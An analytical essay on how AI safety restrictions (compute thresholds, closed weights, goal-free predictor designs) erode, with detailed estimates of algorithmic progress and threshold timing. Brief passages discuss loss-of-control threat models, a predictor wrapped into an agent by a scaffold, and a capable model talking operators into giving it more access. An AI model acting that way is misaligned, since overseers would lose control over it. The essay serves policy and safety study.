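# How fast AI safety restrictions erode: compute thresholds, closed weights and non-agentic design

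## The three restrictions and how each wears out

Three kinds of restriction recur among the many that governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed or adopted for powerful AI. Some laws and bills attach duties to an AI model according to how much computing power was used to train it. Many developers keep their models on their own servers, so that customers can use a model without having a copy. One group of researchers wants to build systems that answer questions about the world but have no goals in it. A restriction here means any rule or design choice meant to stop people from building a dangerous capability, obtaining one, or putting one into action. Each of the three can erode, meaning that it loses its effect over time without being repealed, and each does so in a different way.

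### From training to action

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

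Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives figures of about 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, roughly a thousand times as much for GPT-3, a language model from the same period, and more than 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the first model to pass that mark.

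Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy, run and change it, so developers choose how much access to give. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic accepted requests to Claude 4 from other companies' software. Meta and DeepSeek put the weights of Llama 4 and R1 online for anyone to download, which makes them open-weight models. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights.

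Running a finished model is called inference. A person asks for a travel plan, and the model produces an itinerary from what training has left in its weights about geography, trains and food. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material: a developer might take a general model and train it some more on a large collection of radiological images. This is cheap by comparison. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet the safety report by Bengio and colleagues describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had taken from the outputs of a stronger model. (Training on a stronger model's outputs is known as distillation.)

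On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs it repeatedly. Suppose the traveller wants the tickets as well as the plan. A short program can buy them using the same weights that produced the itinerary. It asks the model for the next step, opens the web page named in the answer, feeds the page's contents back in, and repeats this until it has bought the tickets.

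The model and the program together now form an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. A predictor answers questions about what is or would be the case, and its developers do not train it to bring anything about. If a newspaper asks for a candidate's chance of winning an election, a predictor gives its best estimate, say 40%, while an agent whose goal is her victory gives whatever number will get her voters to turn out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They allow a predictor to forecast the behaviour of liars and schemers, and even the effects of its own answers, as long as it does not select answers for those effects.

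### Three conditions for dangerous agency

The clearest reason to restrict compute, access and goals comes from an argument about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems pursue goals people did not choose and that people can no longer stop them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) argues that this danger requires three conditions at once. It calls them the pillars of agency, and each is a matter of degree.

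Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the resources it can use. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but lacks affordances because they cannot act on the world. Goal-directedness is the hardest to define. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it gains one if its developer counts mistakes on one category double, because that extra weight does not come from the data.

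The paper argues that loss of control requires knowledge, goals and affordances together, and it considers what happens when each is missing. A system with knowledge and goals but no affordances cannot change anything. A system with knowledge and wide affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. A system with goals and affordances but only narrow competence, such as a self-driving car, can cause accidents but probably cannot plan an escape from human control, although the paper raises the concern that several narrow systems might collude. It concludes that removing any one condition would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". The system it proposes has no goals and very few affordances, on the ground that safety engineering should not depend on a single safeguard.

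This argument is conceptual, and its proponents have since stated it more cautiously. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview published in March 2026 by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, says only that removing a condition substantially reduces the risk. This weaker claim is easier to defend because in practice a condition rarely disappears completely. Even a system with no internet access has some affordances as long as people read its answers and act on them.

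Each restriction targets one of the three conditions. A compute limit targets intelligence, since capability has so far grown with training compute. The limit is crude, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a specialised biological model might help a weapon-maker with a tiny fraction of the compute a chatbot needs. A limit on access and deployment targets affordances. While the weights sit on the developer's servers, the developer decides which tools the model gets, can watch what customers do with it and can cut them off. A goal-free design targets goal-directedness. The leading proposal is LawZero's Scientist AI, which predicts probabilities and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues have proved a safety bound for it under stated assumptions.

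The argument applies even if the three conditions are not all met by one piece of software. A person can supply the goal, a scaffold the internet connection and a predictor the relevant knowledge. So even if a restriction removes a condition from the model, somebody else can put it back. The proof for the predictor covers harm from the predictor's own hidden aims. It does not cover people misusing an honest predictor, and it does not prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

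A system might also supply the missing conditions itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical commentary, agrees that the three conditions are a good way to describe risky agents but adds that "enough intelligence can lead to the other two trivially". A very capable model might, for example, talk its operators into giving it more access. Whether that would happen is a dispute about the nature of advanced AI. It is separate from erosion, which covers what other people and technical progress do to a restriction, and it calls for different evidence. The evidence on erosion includes training costs, release dates and working scaffolds, much of which can be measured today. If the critic is right, restrictions will fail sooner than erosion alone implies, so an estimate based on erosion is best read as an upper limit on how long a restriction will last.

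### A test for erosion

Whether a restriction has eroded depends on when someone not bound by it can do what it is meant to prevent, and at what cost.

"Someone outside it" may be a company whose training runs stay below a legal threshold, a laboratory in a country without the law, a thief, or a hobbyist with a downloaded file. Pilz and colleagues distinguish three groups: large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. It helps to name the actor, because a restriction may stop holding back the second group years before it stops holding back the third.

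"The thing it exists to prevent" means the capability or the action, not a breach of the rule. A compute threshold has eroded if a developer below it can build a model as dangerous as those above it, with no duty to test it. This could happen even if every developer above the threshold complied fully with the law, so compliance figures would not show the erosion.

The test includes the money, compute, skill and time needed to get around a restriction. People leave this part out most often, and without it the test gives silly results. Almost any restriction fails against an adversary with unlimited resources, and hardly any fails for everyone on the same day. When a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes down a dangerous open-weight model, determined people can still find a copy elsewhere, but the safety report by Bengio and colleagues describes the removal as a significant barrier to many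 casual wrongdoers.

Image recognition shows how fast a barrier based on expense can erode. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Nobody wanted to restrict this ability, but if a restriction had relied on the expense to keep amateurs out, the barrier would have been modest in 2017 and gone by 2021, even if the rules had stayed the same.

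### Three shapes of decay

**A steady fall in a required quantity.** The ImageNet figures trace this shape, and it is the one that wears down a compute limit. Pilz and colleagues call it the access effect: over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment. In their model a sum of money *i* buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ stands for the price performance of hardware, and the budget yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ stands for the efficiency of algorithms. Put together,

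*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve each year, so the money needed for a fixed *p* keeps falling. The largest investors reach a new capability first, then secondary actors, then individuals.

The two functions affect a legal threshold differently, however. A threshold is a fixed value of *b*. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ, so more developers can afford a training run of that size, but each of them still crosses the threshold and takes on the legal duties. Better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so developers can reach the same performance with a smaller *b*, below the threshold. Only algorithmic progress lets a dangerous capability be developed below a threshold measured in operations. Where the barrier is simply the expense, both kinds of improvement weaken it.

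Meanwhile, leading models are moving further above any fixed compute threshold. Only GPT-4 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP when Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety cutoff at that level, saying it would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times higher, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Developers of middling models therefore want a fixed threshold raised, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

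Limits on access to a model hold until somebody publishes its weights, and then they end permanently for that model rather than eroding gradually. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. A developer can correct a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but can only offer a new version of an open-weight model and hope that people adopt it. People who want the old version for its flaws will not switch.

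Under the test, the cost to an outsider drops in one step when the weights are published. Someone who wants to run the model without supervision no longer has to train an equivalent or steal the file, and needs only a download and enough hardware. Theft or a leak has the same effect, possibly without even the precautions of a deliberate release, although the safety report identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Another company can also cause this drop by publishing a different model with the same capability. A forecast for this kind of restriction is therefore a guess at a date, with wide margins on both sides, and a trend line through past prices is of little help in making it.

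A goal-free design loses its effect when someone turns the predictor into an agent, which takes little effort from the start. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how this could happen to the Scientist AI, their own goal-free design. A user repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a scaffold carry out the answer, and feeds the resulting observations into the next question. They listed this among the ways people could misuse the system and noted that it could also happen inadvertently. It requires no new algorithm and no retraining. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a scaffold can "easily" give ordinary language models goals, and Bengio has warned in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that people with access to very powerful models could create systems with goals of their own "just by giving them the right instructions".

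These are judgements by people who know the design, not measurements, and a predictor that returns only probabilities may be harder to convert into an agent than a chatbot is. But the designers are admitting a weakness in their own proposal, which is a reason to take them seriously. If they are right, the predictor will be easy to convert as soon as it is finished, so there is no gradual trend to extrapolate. Whether the restriction holds will depend on who can query the predictor and how freely.

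In LawZero's plan, Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. They suggest that a public version accept only factual questions, refuse questions about how agents would behave, and pass the remaining queries through a second copy of the system that estimates the likelihood of harm. These safeguards run on the operator's servers, so anyone with the weights could leave them out. The goal-free design therefore protects against misuse by other people for about as long as access stays restricted.

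## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A compute limit wears out at the speed of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Better training data and better training methods count towards it, as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense. Researchers usually give the speed as a factor *g* per year. If a capability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

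*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

The compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in about 40 months if the rate of decline is 2× a year, 25 months at 3×, 12 months at 10× and 7 months at 50×. Published estimates of the rate span slightly more than this range, largely because the same name is used for different quantities.

### Two methods

The more direct method is to fit a line through the models that reached a fixed score on some test with less training compute than any earlier model that reached it. With compute plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the slope of the line is the rate at which the required compute falls.

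These lines tend to have very few points. In his review of the evidence, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two reasons. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took, and a test stops being useful once most models score near the top. With so few points, two models can determine the estimated rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, so a line through that pair implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

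The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, including those that were never the cheapest. In a common version, a system's capability score *S* depends on its training compute *F* and on the quality of the developer's methods and data, *b*:

*S* = *k* log₁₀ *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the number of points that ten times more compute adds. Researchers estimate it from families of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. They then work out *b* for all the other models and see how fast it rises. If it rises by Δ*b* points a year, the rate of progress follows from

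log₁₀ *g* = Δ*b* / *k*.

Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that scores at a fixed compute budget rise by 5 points a year. A year of progress then has the same effect as using about 3.2 times more compute (half an order of magnitude).

In this method, *b* is whatever compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any mistake elsewhere in the model ends up in *b*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, 2025) used this method and estimated *k* from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Its main result was 6× a year. A simpler regression gave 20×, and drawing lines gave a median of about 10×, with individual lines ranging from 2× to 400×.

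Some of these models also assume that all developers have equally good methods on any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction. Ho calls this argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that true growth might be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated.

### From 3× to 60×

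The best-known estimate, now dated, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of slightly under 3× a year. A recalculation on newer data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year but left the central estimate at 3×.

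*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also gives a figure of about 3× a year, but for the cost of running models rather than training them, so it does not confirm the other 3× figure. The researchers collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the amount of text each model read and wrote during a test. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from competition, they then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, a fall of about 3× a year remained. Prices fell fastest for the hardest work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31× a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7×.

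The high estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Scher drew trend lines through models released between 2023 and 2025, one for every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16× a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement came to 57×, which he rounded to 60×. The individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. After taking other studies into account, Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

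Two months later Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This was his judgement of the existing literature, with no new measurement. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his answer might change from day to day. He thought it was informative to compare GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025 that took the same amount of training compute and scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That improvement corresponds to 2× to 5× a year.

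Work published since February 2026 has mostly produced lower figures for training. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) puts progress at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found progress of 1.57× a year. Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, pools four older estimates into a baseline of 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×, but mainly studies the efficiency of running models. The price of running models has fallen faster than *The Price of Progress* found. In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks has fallen 13× a year since 2023, a figure that includes cheaper hardware and any effect of competition.

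| Estimate | What falls | Data | Factor per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute, mostly pretraining | Scores combined across benchmarks | 6× | 2×–50× across model families |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Compute to run a model | Open-weight prices, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5×–6.8× (90%) |
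| Scher, for MIRI | Training compute, catch-up | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× weighted | 2×–200× around a forecast of 20× (80%) |
| Ho, February 2026 | All training compute | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining compute, small models | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49×–1.65× |
| Roodman | Price of a benchmark score | Five benchmarks since 2023 | 13× | – |

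Policy documents quote different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites 3× to 60×. Readers need to know which quantity a number describes before they can use it.

### Why the numbers disagree

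The largest difference is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how much less compute later developers need to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. Catch-up progress is easy to observe, since researchers need only release dates, scores and compute estimates. To estimate frontier progress, they have to extrapolate from small experiments how an old method would have performed with modern amounts of compute.

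Catching up is probably faster, because followers know that the capability is possible, sometimes know how the leader achieved it, and can distil the leader's model, which can save a great deal of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute spent on the teacher. In their main 2025 analysis, Ho and his co-authors excluded models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to relate a model's own compute to its capability. Scher included them, arguing that real followers will use whatever models exist. Scher's choice seems right for measuring how fast catch-up would erode a restriction, provided that followers can query the stronger model.

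Older and newer estimates also differ in whether they include post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining. The 2024 study excluded it. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which Ho and a colleague estimated was equivalent to roughly a tenfold reduction in pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Part of that reduction comes from shifting compute from training to answering. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appeared seven and a half months later, used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher. The newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the same tests, and measures of training compute leave out that increase.

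Better data may explain more of the progress than new algorithms do. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, argued that developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often AI-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, though he thought true algorithmic advances had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea directly by training every combination of model recipe and public data collection from 2019 to 2025 and scoring the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about fifteenfold, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two factors. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, since much of it went into making very large training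 runs possible, and their experiment was too small to show that.

A high score can also overstate capability. Developers tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Both problems get worse with time, so later models look more efficient than they are. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry some of their skill over to new tasks.

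A reader of Scher's analysis objected that two outliers, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute, so whichever model matched them next would look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 starts the line that falls 30,000× a year, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less compute about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim about outliers but still considered the estimate too high, because of benchmark tuning and the extra text that reasoning models produce. Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts for the compute needed to score 65 on the index, which was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in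 September 2025. Scher predicted that it would fall 20× within a year, and the critic predicted about 13×. Both forecasts fell due on 29 September 2026, and scoring them would be an easy way to test the method.

I­n my reading the median is the better summary of Scher's data, since one absurd line cannot move it far.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against all the fast estimates. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pretraining compute, fitting this upper boundary on older models and checking it against newer ones. The boundary hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept advancing in mathematics. If the compute needed for a given score were falling tenfold a year on those four benchmarks, newer models should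 have exceeded the old boundary, unless scores were already close to their ceiling. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to recent and difficult tests, which may be where most of the progress occurred. A rate measured on one set of skills may therefore be badly wrong for another, including the dangerous skills that a restriction targets.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All the figures so far assume that progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important innovations. They describe an improvement by a function *f*(*C*), such that a run using the new method and *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP matches a run using the old method and *C* FLOP. If *f* is constant, runs of every size gain by the same factor, but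 if *f* grows with *C*, large developers gain more than small ones.

The experiment compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, the design that replaced it. The researchers trained small versions of both at many sizes and fitted the curve

*L* = 1.9 + *A* / *C*ᵅ,

in which *L* is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. They found an α of about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Because the exponents differ, the gap between the two designs widens with scale. In the first version of the paper the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29.

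Most of the other innovations they tested gave small gains that did not grow with compute. The researchers then extended the curves to the compute budgets of leading developers. In the first version, the total gain was more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, or 2.23× a year. In the revised version, it is 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level assigned to 2023, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The revised gain is the product of three factors: 352 from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of data, and 2.6 from everything that does not depend on scale. Much of what looked like steady progress from many inventions may therefore have come from two whose benefits grew with compute.

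The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes that the curves hold across five or six further orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho accepts that scale dependence partly explains the fast measured progress but doesn't think one small study settles the question. He also notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

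Algorithmic progress appears to have helped small developers much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, used figures from the first version of their paper to calculate the gain for a fixed compute budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at that budget grew 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of the gain came from the Transformer. For developers whose budgets kept growing, efficiency grew 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. The difference may be larger still, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each word, as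 a fixed gain of 2×, while Tillman cites studies that put it at 7× or 20× in larger runs and still growing.

A trend measured on large models therefore should not be extended down to very small ones. *The Closing Window* warns that people could one day train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on a single consumer chip. If most gains depend on scale, the required compute should fall more slowly as it approaches what such hardware can supply. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop raising capability unless training compute also grows.

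Two things weaken this reassurance. First, nobody has a comparable experiment for post-training, where much recent progress has occurred, although Tillman expects that progress to depend on scale too. Second, better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that large models can tolerate more low-quality data, so a small developer that cannot benefit from the newest architecture may still benefit from downloading a better dataset.

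Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the starting point. The same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them is constant in that calculation. In *Do Scale-Dependent Algorithms Cut Against a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this hardly distorts the figures AI companies use internally, because they probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old. He is guessing about their practice and asks them to publish the data. His argument offers little reassurance about the long historical series, which compare recent models with very old ones.

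### Whether AI-assisted research has changed the rate

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so the compute needed for a capability could be falling faster than any historical rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 finding that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that the work is changing, but it measures programming output, and more code does not necessarily mean that a capability takes less compute.

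The data cannot yet show whether efficiency gains accelerated in 2026. Patel and Han's methods and datasets end in 2025, and the most recent of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools ends in November 2025.

Tadepalli's model can help estimate the size of the effect. In recent years, the staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year and efficiency by about 2.5, so efficiency doubled slightly more than once for each doubling of research effort. If AI systems made total research effort grow faster, efficiency should grow faster roughly in proportion. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Uncertainty about efficiency progress also contributes more to the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration than all the model's other inputs combined. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments,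 which may limit progress however many researchers there are.

Different sources of progress may respond differently to automated research. Patel and Han cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by training on several versions of a dataset and keeping the best. Improvements that show up only in very large runs are harder to find this way, because each trial takes a lot of compute. For now, the sensible adjustment is to give more weight to the upper half of the published ranges for 2026 and after, without making a new numerical estimate.

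### Choosing a rate

Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for estimating when developers with less compute will match a capability that a leading model already has. Ho's 10× a year is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 2× to 50×. Scher's 20× is defensible where followers can freely distil from leading models. The older 3× leaves out post-training, so it is too slow as a central estimate here but still worth including as a slow case.

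The fast rates are estimated from about two years of data and are most reliable over one or two years. At 10× a year, the compute needed for a capability would fall by a factor of a million in six years. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and their algorithms don't look different enough to account for a fall that large.

If a cap binds every developer, followers have no stronger new model to learn from, and gains that depend on larger runs stop accumulating. A rate of 2× to 3× for the fall in compute needed is therefore a better starting point. Tillman argues that a hard cap would hold up better than forecasts based on 3× imply. That argument relies on pretraining experiments, so a cautious planner would still check what happens at 10×.

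For a small group training a model from scratch, the low-compute experiments suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Cheaper hardware reduces the cost further. *From AGI to ASI* puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5× a year, so the cost of such a project would fall by a factor of roughly 2 to 3 a year. These rates don't apply to groups that download a capable model and fine-tune it, as most will if they can.

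The computation needed to run a finished model falls by a factor of about 3 a year, and the price customers pay falls by a factor of 5 to 13. These rates are suited to estimating how many people could afford to run a dangerous model, or how many copies one person could run, but not to assessing a limit on training compute.

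## Working out when a compute threshold stops doing its job

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties, or a ban, apply to a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. Anyone with an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress can work out roughly when developers will be able to train a model with a given capability without crossing the threshold.

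### How long a threshold covers a capability

A capability that takes *C*₀ FLOP today will take *C*₀/*g*ᵗ after *t* years, where *g* is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. A threshold of *T* FLOP stops covering the capability when that amount has fallen to *T*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*T*) / ln *g* years.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio is 10, and ln 10 is about 2.30. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, ln *g* is about 1.10, so the threshold covers the capability for about 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1 years, or 25 months. At 10× a year, the threshold covers it for 12 months. At 60×, the highest headline estimate in the previous section, it covers it for 7 months.

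Only the ratio of *C*₀ to *T* matters. A capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP stays above the same threshold for twice as long. One that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP drops below it in under four months if the compute required falls 10× a year. A specialised biological model may never have been above it.

Both inputs are estimates. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When its researchers tried this on models with known compute, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size moves the date by about four months at 10× a year and by almost nine at 3×. The choice of rate matters more, since going from 3× to 60× moves the date by a year and a half. *C*₀ will also be too high if the first developer to reach the capability used compute inefficiently, so it is safer to use the smallest amount with which anyone has reached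 it so far.

Cheaper chips do not bring a capability below a threshold that counts operations, but they do change who can afford it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million and the fall in the price of compute at about 1.35× a year. The two kinds of progress multiply, so the cost of a capability falls by a factor of 1.35*g* a year. The time until it drops from *K*₀ dollars to *K* dollars is

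*t* = ln(*K*₀/*K*) / ln(1.35*g*) years.

At the same prices, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million today. The last column of the table gives the time until it costs $7 million.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From $70 million to $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 40 months | 80 months | 28 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 50 months | 20 months |
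| 10× | 12 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The dollar figures are rough because there is no standard for whether to include salaries and experiments. Falling hardware prices shorten the times most when algorithms improve slowly, and hardly matter when algorithms improve 60× a year.

The thresholds now in force require developers above them to test their models and report to the authorities, but do not forbid anything. Under such a law, *t* is the warning time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in a model that the regulator knows about and its possible appearance in models that nobody has to report. Raising the threshold by a factor *m* shortens this time by ln *m* / ln *g* years. A tenfold increase therefore shortens it by 25 months at 3× a year and by 12 months at 10×. The reduction is the same for every capability that starts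 out above the new threshold.

### More models above the line every year

A threshold can also fail in the opposite direction as budgets grow. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Second-tier companies can therefore meet a threshold a few years after only the leading laboratory could, and rules written for the most dangerous models then apply to ordinary ones.

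Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

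Providers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that they can argue against the classification when they notify it.

By mid-2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably passed the mark, not counting fine-tuned versions separately, and could not rule out another 22. The list contained the leading models of the day, but the threshold was low enough to also include weaker ones, such as a model from the oil company Aramco and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet it was too high to cover DeepSeek-V3, a much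 stronger model from December 2024, whose training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to developer figures cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

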